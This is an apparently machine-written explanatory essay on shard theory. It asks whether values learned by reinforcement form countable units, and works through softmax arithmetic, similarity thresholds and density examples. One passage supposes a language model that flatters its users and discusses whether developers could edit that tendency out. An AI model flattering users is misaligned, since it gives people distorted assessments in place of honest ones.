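# Do Learned Motivations Come in Discrete Units? What Counts as a Shard and Whether the Division Is Justified

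## Learned motivations and the idea of a shard

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how a system that learns from reward comes to have values. It covers people, whose brains produce reward signals when they taste sugar or see a friend smile, and artificial neural networks, which engineers train with numerical rewards. The theory claims that such learning normally produces many smaller influences on decisions rather than a single overall goal. These influences were strengthened by past rewards and are activated by particular situations, such as a pull towards juice when juice is near, or towards company when a friend comes to mind. A shard is one of these influences, or more exactly a set of computations strengthened by similar past rewards.

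Pope, Turner and colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays on LessWrong, an online forum with a large AI safety readership. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Their main essay, "The shard theory of human values", appeared in September 2022. In a June 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope gave two reasons for starting with people: anyone who wants an AI to share human values should know what those values are and how they arise, and copying the process that produced them might also copy aspects of them that nobody would have thought to specify.

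### Reward, credit and networks

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps and sometimes receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so the learning procedure has to work out which actions to credit or blame for an outcome. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the credit assignment problem. For example, a chess program that wins after forty moves gets one reward, even though some of those moves were probably bad.

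The agents discussed here are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, that change only during training. For each input, every unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers that reach it. A circuit is a group of connected units that together perform a recognizable task, such as detecting a red disk in the middle of an image. A policy network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action.

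The last layer of a policy network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: in the notation of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\theta(s,a)$ for the logit of action $a$ in situation $s$,

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta(s,a'))}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions therefore give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and raising any one logit lowers the probabilities of the other two actions.

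Reward changes these numbers. In the simplest version of the standard learning rule, when the agent takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, the rule adds $\eta R\,(1-\pi(a|s))$ to the logit of that action, where $\eta$ is a step size. It subtracts $\eta R\,\pi(a'|s)$ from the logit of every other action $a'$. Suppose the agent picks the 9 percent action and gets a reward of 1, with a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use in practice). The logits move from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and the chosen action's probability rises from 9 to about 30 percent.

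The reward enters this arithmetic only as a multiplier on the change, so it can shape the network without the network representing it or aiming at it. Shard theory starts from this point, which Turner (2022) developed in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If engineers reward a robot for picking up trash, they strengthen whichever subroutines recognized the trash, went after it and put it away. Whether the finished robot also cares about reward is a separate question, and Turner thought that in general it would not. He thought many people expect a clever trained agent to seek reward because they treat reward as a statement of how good each outcome is.

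The example assumed a table with a separate entry for every pairing of situation and action. This simplification matters to whether motivations come in units, because the entries in a table are independent by construction. Changing the entry for reaching when juice is in view does not affect the entry for smiling at a friend. In a deep network, the same weights affect the logits in many situations, so a reward for reaching towards juice also shifts, at least slightly, what the network will do in front of a cup, a lollipop or a friend. How far those shifts spread depends on what the network has already learned.

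### From a reflex to a bid

To apply this to people, Pope and Turner made three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the folded outer part that does most of the learned processing, starts life with close to random fine wiring, so the genome does not specify particular values in it. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it constantly predicts incoming sensations and uses the errors to correct itself. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning, in which simple reward circuits laid down by the genome strengthen whatever computations led up to a reward.

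Their running example is a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby's movements are mostly random or reflexive. Eventually the baby happens to grab a pouch and taste the juice, and a circuit that responds to sugar produces a reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that were active just before the reward, including something like "if juice is in front of me, grab it". At this stage the baby has little more than a learned reflex, which works only when the right image falls on the retina.

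The brain's credit assignment cannot be very precise at this point. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, told the same story with a lollipop and suggested that a crude version might strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, except what was already running just before that. Such a rule would strengthen the circuit that responds to a bright red disk and the one that moves the hand, along with the crying that brought an adult with the lollipop and a few meaningless twitches. The twitches gain little from later rewards, because they do not reliably lead to any, but the crying and the reaching can chain together and grow stronger. So a single reward strengthens a bundle of computations that are grouped at first only because they ran at about the same time.

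Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is giving the baby a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that includes juice as an object with a location. The world model can represent a juice pouch behind the baby's back, even though the baby can't see it. Computations that respond to the represented juice therefore lead to sugar more often than computations that respond to a patch of color, so reward strengthens them more. From then on, in Pope and Turner's account, the juice-shard is mostly about juice, not the taste of sugar, and still less the reward signal.

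A world model also makes crude planning possible. The baby can imagine a short sequence of actions before acting, such as turning round, crawling to the table and reaching up. Reward strengthens this planning like any other computation, because plans that the baby predicts will lead to juice quite often do.

The baby also learns to care about things other than juice. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by Turner's research center, uses friendship as its example. When a friend's smile produces a reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Now suppose the juice is in one room and the friend is in another. Both shards are active, but the baby can't go to both rooms at once. Pope and Turner describe the selection of a single plan as a kind of bidding. When the juice-shard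 activates, it influences the choice of plan in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. "Bid" is shorthand for that influence, and the shard doesn't need to calculate or have interests of its own to make one. In a policy network, the simplest reading would be that a bid adds to some logits and subtracts from others, though Pope and Turner did not commit themselves to any rule for combining bids.

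The juice example makes shard theory look more like stimulus and response than its creators intended. Pope said on the AXRP podcast that a state of mind can activate a shard, and that the shard can influence what a person thinks next. His example was a shard that activates when a person notices that they are thinking rudely and redirects their thoughts. Such a shard may produce no outward behavior, which makes it much harder to identify than one that makes someone reach for a juice pouch.

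Pope also loosened the assumptions about the brain. He said that the genome specifies some regions more than others, and that some circuits are innate, such as the one that keeps the heart beating. The most awkward case he raised was an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although they had never got anything good from it. Pope's explanation, which he credited to the neuroscience-minded alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt. Learning connects that predictor to the sprayer in the rat's world model, and a hardwired rule can then make the sprayer attractive when the body is short of salt. That seems reasonable, and Pope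 did not think it took him far from reinforcement learning. But it means that an animal's history of rewards doesn't determine everything it will pursue, so sometimes a motivation can't be traced back to rewards that strengthened it.

### Whether shards can be counted

The number of shards in a baby may not be well defined. Pope and Turner write of the juice-shard and the friend-shard as if they were separate parts, which suggests that a baby with both has at least two shards and that better instruments could reveal how many more there are. But Pope has also described learned values as a continuous distribution of computations, in which "shard" refers to a region where they are concentrated. Counting such regions may be no more exact than counting the hills in a range.

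Pope was also cautious about this in the interview. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether the same shard could help both to propose plans and to judge them. Pope answered that an opinion on that would be "overstepping my epistemic grounding". One could say that some shards specialize in proposing and others in judging, or that there are different versions of one underlying shard, and he saw no basis for preferring either description. He was more willing to say that choosing food from a list and reflecting on moral philosophy activate "different populations or different distributions of shards". His answer leaves no settled way to apply the word, since two people could agree on everything the baby does and still disagree about how many shards were involved.

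Whether learned motivations come in discrete units is probably in part a question about words, but at least a few practical hopes depend on the answer. If the motivations are separate components, investigators could in principle list the ones in a trained network and look for anything alarming. Udell rested an argument about AI safety on something close to this. He proposed that training might give an AI some shards of human value alongside "a lot of other random alien nonsense shards", and that the human ones would then bargain for what people care about as the system grew more capable. Whether an AI has human-value shards is a yes-or-no question only if shards have boundaries. Without boundaries, investigators could still make a rough map of where the network's values are concentrated, but two of them could divide the map differently without either being wrong.

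Whether motivations have separate parts also matters to developers who hope to change one value and leave the rest alone. Suppose they want a language model to stop flattering its users. If flattery rests on its own component, they can weaken that component and keep the model's tact and its willingness to help. If the same weights produce all three, weakening flattery will affect the other two. Separate components would not guarantee a clean edit, though. Udell allowed that shards, being circuits in one large network, might or might not share the machinery that detects what is going on around them. If two shards share a detector, altering it could affect both, even if they are otherwise distinct.

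Inner conflict is easiest to describe in terms of parts. In the interview, Filan brought up people who keep Oreos away from themselves so as not to eat them, and Pope explained the habit in terms of shards. An agent with one fixed value for Oreos and another for fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to keep the packet out of sight. In shard theory, the shards that are active while the person thinks about health lead the person to keep the packet out of sight, so that the shards that respond to the sight of an Oreo don't activate. Udell gave a similar reading of a law student who turns down the most prestigious offer for fear of becoming an egotist, and of a drinker who stays away from the bar for weeks and then goes back.

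Taken literally, these are relations between separate things, with one shard, or an alliance of them, working against another. But the Oreo case does not require separate shards. A single undivided system also has a reason to hide the packet if its preferences shift with what it sees and it can predict the shift. For such a system, "part of me wants the Oreo" would be a figure of speech for "I will want it when I see it". The Oreo case is evidence against an agent with fixed values, but it fits both the literal and the figurative reading.

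These hopes also require different degrees of division between motivations. A list requires boundaries that different investigators would draw in the same place. A clean edit requires only that the effects of a change stay local, and a literal conflict requires two influences that are active together and push in opposite directions. Developers might well be able to reduce flattery in a model without changing anything else they measure, and still have no factual basis for saying how many motivations the model has.

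## What counts as one shard

Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations downstream of similar past reinforcement events, which are occasions when reward strengthened whatever led to it. A baby's juice-shard therefore includes the reflex to grab a juice pouch in view, the tendency to crawl to the kitchen at the thought of juice, and anything else that juice has strengthened. They call each of these components a subshard.

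Counting shards by this definition requires deciding how similar two events must be for what they produced to count as one shard, and Pope and Turner gave no measure of similarity. People who talk about shards also often distinguish motivations instead by what they steer towards, when they activate, or which circuit carries them out. These criteria mostly give the same count in the juice story, which is probably part of its appeal, but they give different counts in other cases.

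### Four ways to draw the boundary

Grouping by history puts two computations in the same shard if similar rewards strengthened them. This fits the theory's account of where values come from. It is also practical for artificial networks, because engineers can record every reward and the weight changes that followed. But the number of shards then depends on facts about training that may be impossible to recover from the final weights. Suppose two training runs ended with the same weights, one after rewards for juice alone and the other after rewards for juice and for hugs. The two networks would behave identically in every situation, yet they could contain different numbers of shards.

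Grouping by target puts two computations together if they steer towards the same outcome. Most shards get their names this way. Leon Lang, then on a training program for alignment researchers, combined target with history in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023). He defined a shard as a set of computations that particular contexts activate and that once helped the agent reach the same type of reinforcement event. If engineers reward a robot for picking things up, all the computations that help it do so belong to a "pick up object" shard. Lang compared the result to a forest in which each tree is one shard. The trunk is an action that led directly to a reward, and the branches are actions that led towards the trunk.

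What a computation brings about can come to differ from what originally strengthened it, though. In one of Lang's examples, a person develops a desire to see apples, which at first leads to many apples. Later the person also comes to value art and satisfies both desires by buying pictures of apples. The desire to see apples belongs with everything else that real apples strengthened if we group computations by their history, but at least partly with the taste for art if we group them by what they now bring about. Lang's definition groups by history here, since it requires only that the computation used to be useful.

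Grouping by context puts computations together if they activate on the same inputs, including sights, sounds and thoughts. This criterion can be both too fine and too coarse. It separates grabbing a pouch from crawling to the kitchen, because seeing a pouch activates the first and remembering one activates the second. It also groups the baby's pull towards the fridge with a learned wariness of the stove, because being in the kitchen activates both.

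Grouping by mechanism puts two influences together if the same circuit produces them. This grouping matters most to someone who wants to edit a network, and it can be tested by silencing a circuit and seeing which influences disappear. The short definition in *Shard Theory* combines mechanism with context: shards are computations that steer behavior, and reward makes the circuits that implement them more likely to trigger on similar inputs. Circuits in a trained network overlap, so someone still has to decide how much overlap makes two of them one, even though "circuit" sounds more definite than "similar".

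Training can also change what counts as one shard. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (Beren Millidge, 2022) suggests that circuits activate more strongly the more closely the present situation resembles those in which reward strengthened them, and that shards which are often active together might merge. For example, a child who only ever gets juice from her grandmother has two shards by history, because sugar strengthened one set of computations and affection strengthened another. But the two sets are nearly always active at the same time, and after enough training a single circuit might perform both. If she later starts buying her own juice, they could separate again.

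### Donuts, families and accidents

Pope and Turner preferred to speak of a donut-shard rather than a donut value, because hardly anyone would list donuts among their values. But it is hard to tell whether an urge to eat a donut comes from a donut-shard. Suppose a colleague brings a box of donuts to the office and someone feels drawn to it. The cause might be a donut-shard strengthened by past donuts, a hedonic shard that steers towards pleasant experiences in general, or a social shard that steers towards joining in with what other people are doing. Any of the three would lead the person to take a donut.

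Watching someone eat a donut doesn't reveal whether one shard or several produced the choice. Suppose shards' bids add up, and eating the donut gets a total score of 2.4 while leaving it gets 0. The softmax function then gives about a 92 percent chance of eating it, whether a donut-shard supplied all 2.4 or three shards supplied 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

An experimenter can learn something by changing the situation, such as by offering the donut when nobody else is around, or offering something tastier alongside it. If the urge vanishes when the colleagues leave, company was contributing, but that could mean either that a social shard produced the urge or that a donut-shard activates mainly in company. To tell which, the experimenter would have to offer another way of joining in, such as a coffee, and see whether it satisfies the person just as well. These experiments can separate the influences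 by target but not by history, because most office donuts came with sugar, pleasure and company together, and each one would have strengthened all three influences. Grouped by history, they may well be one shard, even if they have three targets.

Turner's example of a family-shard raises a different problem, because its subshards steer towards different futures. Suppose a father at home feels drawn to spend the evening with his children, but at work, thinking about their school fees, he feels drawn to take an extra shift. Similar events, such as his children's delight and his partner's gratitude, could have strengthened both influences. There is one family-shard if we count by history, but there seem to be two if we count by target, since he can't spend the same evening in both places.

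One could restore the single shard by describing its target more abstractly, for example as the good of the family, but that target might also cover his wish to exercise more and his dislike of a neighbor's dog. Almost any motivations can be grouped under a sufficiently abstract target, and even the juice-shard splits into apple and orange if the target is specific enough. So the target criterion, like the history criterion, leaves open how finely to divide shards, even though it doesn't use the word "similar".

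The father's preferences don't form a single fixed ranking either. At home he ranks the evening with his children above the extra shift, and at work he ranks them the other way round. A ranking that changed with context could describe both choices, but then what we call the family-shard would be several rankings.

Lang raised a third difficulty himself. Credit assignment can strengthen a useless action that happens to come shortly before a reward, like the baby's twitches in the lollipop story. Suppose a robot spins once before picking up a piece of trash, and training strengthens the spin even though it contributes nothing. Lang had defined shards as computations that were useful for steering toward reward, so the spin can't be part of one. He concluded that an agent has two types of computation, those that were useful in this way and those that were not.

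The arithmetic of the simple learning rule in the previous section shows that such an accident can be large. Let the robot choose between spinning, with a probability of 10 percent, and not spinning, with 90 percent, before an equally certain reward of 1. If it happens to spin, a step size of 1 adds 0.9 to the logit for spinning and subtracts 0.9 from the other, and the probability of spinning jumps to about 40 percent. If it doesn't spin, the rule shifts each logit by only 0.1 in the opposite direction. Writing $p$ for the probability of spinning, $\eta$ for the step size and $R$ for the reward, the average change in the logit for spinning is

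$$p\,\eta R(1-p) - (1-p)\,\eta R p = 0.$$

On average, then, the reward neither encourages the spin nor removes it. A lucky early run can make the spin common, and it may stay common until an unlucky run reverses the effect or the spin starts to hinder the robot, for example by slowing it down.

In this case leaving out the spin seems wrong for most purposes. A list of all the robot's shards in Lang's sense would not fully explain its behavior, and the omission could matter if the accidental action were more dangerous than a spin. Pope and Turner's wording avoids the problem because it requires only that a computation be downstream of similar events, so the spin belongs to the same shard as picking up trash. That may be the better choice, but it means that only some of the computations in the shard steer towards trash, while the rest don't steer towards anything in particular.

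Lang noticed another problem with the word "useful", which arises in actor-critic methods. These methods train a second component, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a situation. Training strengthens an action if it leads to a situation that the critic rates more highly than the previous one. If the critic is mistaken, an action can gain strength without ever having brought the agent closer to reward. A commenter on Lang's post thought this mattered more than Lang had allowed. The difference between steering towards reward and steering towards what the agent judges to be an increase in value was a main source of the commenter's intuitions about what agents end up caring about.

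### How similar is similar enough

The problem with "similar" arises even when the events are simple and everyone agrees on how alike they are. For example, a child might experience four kinds of reinforcement event: juice at home, juice at her grandmother's, milk, and a hug. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, suppose the two juices score 0.9 with each other, either juice scores 0.6 with milk, milk scores 0.3 with a hug, and either juice scores 0.2 with a hug. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them.

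Two events are linked if their similarity is at or above a chosen threshold. Events connected by links, directly or through other events, form a group, and the computations strengthened within one group form one shard. The choice of threshold determines how many shards there are.

| Threshold | Groups of events | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | juice at home; juice at grandmother's; milk; hug | 4 |
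| 0.8 | both juices; milk; hug | 3 |
| 0.5 | both juices and milk; hug | 2 |
| 0.25 | both juices, milk and hug | 1 |

All the rows describe the same child, and each division has a plausible reading. With three shards she values juice, milk and affection; with two, sweet or filling drinks and affection; and with one, something like comfort.

No count here holds over an unusually wide range of thresholds, so stability gives no reason to prefer one threshold to another. The count is three for thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.9, two above 0.3 and up to 0.6, and one from 0.3 down to 0. Each covers a range of 0.3. If milk had scored 0.85 with the juices and a hug had scored 0.1 with everything else, the count would have been two for every threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.85. The count would then be fairly reliable, because two people could choose quite different thresholds and still agree. Whether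 real motivations look more like that second set of numbers is an empirical question.

The number of shards also depends on the rule for forming groups. At a threshold of 0.25, juice and hugs end up in one shard even though their similarity is only 0.2, because milk scores above the threshold with both (0.6 with juice and 0.3 with hugs). If a stricter rule required every pair in a group to reach the threshold, juice and hugs would have to separate, leaving at least two shards instead of one, and milk could go with either.

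Linking events through intermediate ones also means that a new experience can change how many shards the old ones form. Suppose the child starts to get milk in her father's arms, an event that scores 0.7 with ordinary milk and 0.6 with a hug. At a threshold of 0.5 there were two shards, one for drinks and one for affection. The new event is linked to both, so now there is one. The count would drop even if the new experience had barely changed the child's brain. Allowing an event to belong to several groups avoids the merger, but then the same subshard can belong to more than one shard, so shards no longer divide the child's motivations without overlap.

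There is also more than one way to measure how alike two events are. A measure based on taste puts juice at grandmother's close to juice at home. A measure that gives more weight to who was there might put juice at grandmother's closer to a hug from her than to juice at home. The choice matters because the two measures lead to different predictions about what the child learned from those visits. CHAI's summary of the theory leaves out similarity and applies "shards" to contextually activated influences formed by reinforcement events. Read literally, that wording would make each subshard a shard.

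### Subagents, habits, drives and features

Some terms related to "shard" imply different ways of counting. A subagent is a part of a mind that is itself an agent, with its own goals and some ability to choose how to pursue them. In many models, each subagent has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the subagent prefers them. Subagents are easier to count than shards in principle, because each has a distinct and consistent set of preferences. The father's family-shard would not count as a subagent if it ranked the same two evenings differently at home and at work.

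Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the shard theory team, explained the difference in his critique of the theory in December 2022. A shard need not be rational and may be inactive most of the time. By default it doesn't do its own planning but influences a planner that serves the whole system, in ways that reward has strengthened. The theory's proponents also doubted that even the most advanced shards would have private world models. They didn't want shards to sound like homunculi, little people in the head who each have a complete mind. But Lang quoted Chan's qualification that the theory does allow for "relatively agentic shards".

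The boundary between shards and subagents is not entirely firm. Some writers on subagents include ones that rarely activate and ones that carry out learned routines with hardly any planning. It is also questionable whether shards share one world model. People who are upset remember unhappy events more easily than happy ones, so if different moods activate different shards, each shard may in effect work with a different selection of memories. The term "shard" seems to cover anything from a simple reflex to an elaborate subagent.

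Habits are at the simpler end. A habit is a learned response to a familiar cue, and it can continue after the person has stopped caring about the result. "If juice is in front of me, grab it" could be both a habit and a subshard. The whole juice-shard is more flexible, since it can lead the baby to make a new plan when someone has moved the juice. A commenter on *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory*, the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay, suggested that shard theorists were reinventing behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains behavior through conditioning, except that they were programming agents for which it is true. A reply rejected the comparison and called behaviorism "obviously false". Shard theorists do have a reason to resist the comparison, because if reward strengthens thoughts as well as actions, two people who behave identically before a reward may learn different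 things from it.

A drive, such as hunger or thirst, is usually innate and depends on the state of the body. Shard theory treats the hardwired circuits behind drives mainly as sources of reward, though hunger could also be part of the context that activates a shard. These circuits would not themselves be shards, because shards are learned. Drives and shards are harder to separate in practice than by definition. In the salt-deprived rats, an innate mechanism became attached to an object that had never brought them anything good, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected that the heritability of values leaves less for learning to explain. Lang uses "drives" differently, for the human counterpart of the scores that a policy network gives to actions, which is close to what Pope and Turner mean by bids.

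In neural network research, a feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher makes the network process cats in various contexts and averages the activations, which come out at 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, which may be the network's cat direction. In a real network, the space has thousands of dimensions, and a single set of activations can lie partly along thousands of such directions at once.

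A shard has to influence decisions. Finding a cat direction shows that the network represents cats, but not whether it steers towards them, steers away from them or ignores them. Several shards could also use the same feature. For example, a representation of juice might contribute both to a child's desire to reach for a cup and to her care not to spill it on the carpet. So researchers can't count shards by counting features, even if they have found every feature.

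The last distinction is between shards and skills. Training also strengthens computations for skills such as reading a map or writing a program, and these affect what a system does. Pope discussed the boundary on AXRP when Filan asked what he meant by values. He answered that people's values lead them to prefer some plans to others, and also influence which plans occur to them in the first place. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of a fire crew carrying her to safety, and hardly thinks of an explosion that throws her body clear.

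Filan objected that what people think of first also reflects what they have done before and what is easy for them, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that what counts as a value depends partly on whether the person and other people endorse it. Most people would mind losing the wish to be a good person in the future, but wouldn't mind taking a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python. This seems right about the ordinary meaning of "values", but endorsement can't define shards, because a donut-shard is a shard whether or not anyone endorses it. Endorsement also doesn't identify a component inside a network, because a person may start or stop endorsing an influence while the influence stays the same.

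### Whether the definition does any work

The boundary of a shard can be drawn in many ways, and Chan's main complaint was that he could find no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He did not know how he would find them in a neural network or even in himself. He recommended that shard theorists develop a formal model, even a toy one, and try to locate shards in small trained agents.

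Chan also pointed out that an agent's policy can almost always be cut into fragments, even if the agent is ideally rational and has one utility function. Its choices at breakfast and at work could be two fragments, although the same goal produces both. Finding fragments is therefore not evidence for shard theory in particular. Chan thought the more substantial claim was that the fragments care about different things, such as juice, candy or ice cream, but he said this didn't match his inner experience. In the donut example, his point means that finding a computation that activates near donuts isn't enough. An investigator would also have to show that it steers towards something different than the rest of the system does.

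Lang objected that the definition predicts very little by itself, because it names certain sets of computations without specifying what they will do. He agreed that it implies an agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward, but found this "somewhat tautological", because the learning algorithm already strengthens whatever came before a reward. He thought the definition came closer to making a claim when applied to people, since nobody knows for certain that human brains learn this way. For an artificial agent trained by a standard algorithm, he found it hard to derive a prediction from the definition that was sensible, falsifiable and not already obvious.

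A good reply, which Lang accepted, is that the concept may be useful as a frame rather than as a source of predictions. It may lead people to ask which computations a given training process would strengthen, and so to make claims about mechanisms that can turn out to be false. Someone who thinks only about reward might predict that the trash robot will try to maximize its reward signal, while someone who thinks in terms of shards has to say which computations came before the reward, in which situations they will run again, and what they will do there. Lang said he had seen at least one person reason far better about AI alignment after reading Turner's essay on reward. He also noted that Turner had come to think that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

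The reply justifies using the word "shard", but it doesn't help anyone count shards. A shard can explain a decision without having a definite edge, just as a region of low pressure can explain tomorrow's rain even if a meteorologist doesn't know exactly where the region ends. The frame doesn't support the claim that an agent has seven shards unless whoever makes it also gives a rule for telling shards apart.

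Turner responded to the demand for precision with experiments, beginning with a network that solves mazes, but the definition of a shard has changed little. In March 2026 the LessWrong post *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asked whether the written reasoning of recent language models made it possible to evaluate the theory again. The post described the theory in Chan's words. A reply recommended Lang's breakdown of the claims, and nobody in the discussion offered a newer definition.

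One way to make the definition precise would be to compare the changes that rewards make to a network's weights, rather than the rewarding events themselves. Engineers can record those changes during training. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each item as a combination of a few recurring components, could then sort them, and each component would count as a shard. Two events would be similar if they changed the network in similar ways, so no one would have to decide whether milk is like juice. An accidental spin would also be classified by the change in the weights, whether or not the spin was useful. But before training the autoencoder, an engineer has to choose how many components it may use. With a larger number, a component for juice might well split into one for juice at home and one for juice at grandmother's.

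## The continuous alternative to separate parts

An engineer has to choose how many components the autoencoder may use, but there is a correct number to find only if the network has a fixed number of shards. Pope suggested in June 2022, three months before the main essay on shard theory appeared, that the network probably doesn't have one. He was commenting on a post that announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a group at Charles University in Prague that studies agents made up of other agents.

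The announcement models a person as a list of parts $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that want different things, share a world model, and combine their wants by a rule such as voting. The number of motivations is then the length of the list. Pope doubted that trained systems contain a finite list of parts. He thought they had "something like a continuous distribution over possible internal agents", each implementing different values, and he used "shard" for a dense region of that distribution.

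Pope arrived at the continuous view by considering a three-layer network that can be described equally well as one agent or as three. If each layer specialized perfectly in one task, the network would contain three sets of values, but he expected real training to blur the specialization. Complicated rewards in a complicated environment make a continuous range of behaviors worth learning, and credit assignment is noisy. Both points make sharp borders less likely but don't rule them out. A thermostat responds to a continuous range of temperatures by switching a heater on or off, and a network might likewise use a single circuit for every juice-like situation.

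### What a density requires

Pope did not specify a space of computations, a distance between computations, or a density over that space. Without all three, dense regions are no easier to count than shards.

Depending on the space, each point could be a single unit, a circuit or a larger group that overlaps with others. The phrase "possible internal agents" suggests the larger groups. But a network of only 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ possible groups of units, and nearly all of them do nothing recognizable. A precise version of the continuous view would need a rule for deciding which groups implement values.

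The distance determines which computations are neighbors. It could be based on what they bring about, when they activate, or which weights they use, and these measures can conflict for the same reasons as the criteria in the previous section.

It is also unclear what the density measures. In Pope's comment, the values a person can find by introspection at any moment are samples from the distribution, which suggests that a region is dense if its values often come to mind. But he also defined shards as dense regions in a distribution over computations, which suggests that a region is dense if it contains a lot of machinery. A fear of fire might involve a lot of machinery but almost never come to mind, so it would count as a shard only on the second reading.

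A real network has finitely many units and weights, so its computations are separate points if we count them as groups of units. To get a smooth density, someone has to blur the points together and decide how much to blur them.

### One dense region or two

The effect of blurring is easy to calculate in an idealized case. Suppose we could arrange a child's computations along a line, with similar ones close together. Half of them cluster around 0 and steer towards juice, and half cluster around 3 and steer towards milk. Each cluster follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the density is

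$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x-3), \qquad \varphi(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This curve has two peaks, very close to 0 and 3, each about 0.20 high. It falls to about 0.13 at the midpoint, 1.5. On the continuous picture, the child therefore has two shards, with a fair number of computations between them.

Now suppose an investigator's instruments are imprecise, so that each computation shows up as a small normal bump of width $h$, called the kernel width. Blurring a normal cluster in this way produces a wider normal cluster, with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{1+h^2}$. Two equal normal clusters have separate peaks only if their centers are more than $2s$ apart, because only then does the curve dip at the midpoint. The two peaks therefore remain separate as long as

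$$3 > 2\sqrt{1+h^2}, \quad \text{or} \quad h < \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12.$$

| Kernel width | Depth of the dip, relative to the peaks | Dense regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 1.12 or more | none | 1 |

The child is the same in every row. At a width of 1 there are still two regions by strict counting, but hardly anyone could detect a 1 percent dip in measurements of a real network.

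Changing the distance measure can have an even larger effect. If the investigator measures position by percentile, a computation with 30 percent of the others to its left sits at 30, and each tenth of the scale contains a tenth of the computations. The density is then flat, with no dense regions, even though the computations are in the same order as before. Percentiles are a contrived scale, but showing that another scale is the right one requires an argument. The previous section's similarity threshold raised the same difficulty for reinforcement events, so replacing parts with a density doesn't remove the need to choose a measure.

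The example also gives a reason not to treat the two pictures as opposites. If the milk cluster moves from 3 to 10 and nothing else changes, the density at the midpoint falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at the peaks, and both peaks remain at any kernel width up to about 4.9. It then hardly matters where the investigator draws the border. Shifting it from 4 to 6 reassigns only about 0.003 percent of computations, whereas shifting it from 1 to 2 in the original example reassigned 14 percent.

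Dense regions that far apart are effectively separate parts. Someone who believes in parts and someone who believes in a continuum could agree on how many there are and which one nearly every computation belongs to. Conversely, someone who believes in parts but admits that most circuits overlap is describing something close to a continuum. The two views therefore differ by degree, and they disagree mostly about how empty the space between the regions is. Pope himself used both. Later in the same comment, he described moral philosophy as a negotiation between a person's existing shards and a new one, which is hard to make sense of unless shards are fairly distinct.

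Unlike a decomposition, a density doesn't include a rule for how the parts combine, even when its regions are far apart. Two regions with nothing between them might affect decisions only when both are active. An investigator who studied either one alone would then learn little about what it does.

### Four things that can be discrete

So far the question has been whether a network's components are discrete. People also use "discrete" to describe how components activate, the behavior that results, and how components appear during training. Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

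| | If discrete | If continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Juice and company have separate circuits | Their circuits shade into each other |
| Activation | A circuit is either on or off | A circuit can be active to any degree |
| Behavior | The child switches abruptly from one choice to another | The child's choices shift gradually |
| Appearance during training | A motivation arrives all at once | A motivation grows a little with each reward |

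Separate parts can produce behavior that changes smoothly. A shower's hot and cold taps are separate components, but each can be open to any degree, so the water temperature varies continuously. Similarly, a child could have separate juice and friend circuits, and her tendency to choose juice could still rise smoothly as she gets thirstier.

A continuous system can also produce abrupt behavior. Suppose one undivided system scores every option, and the scores change smoothly as the child walks down a hallway between the juice and her friend. If she always takes the option with the higher score, she will switch abruptly at the point where the scores cross. Under the softmax rule, the switch is less sharp but may still look abrupt. As the juice option's logit goes from 4 below the friend option's to 4 above it, the probability of choosing juice rises from about 2 to 98 percent.

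The same arithmetic applies to training. Suppose the score for reaching towards juice starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with every pouch, while the score for staying put remains at 2. If the child always takes the higher-scoring option, and her parents hand her pouches until she reaches for them herself, she starts reaching after the 21st. To an observer, a new motivation would seem to appear suddenly, although the computation behind it had grown by the same amount with each pouch.

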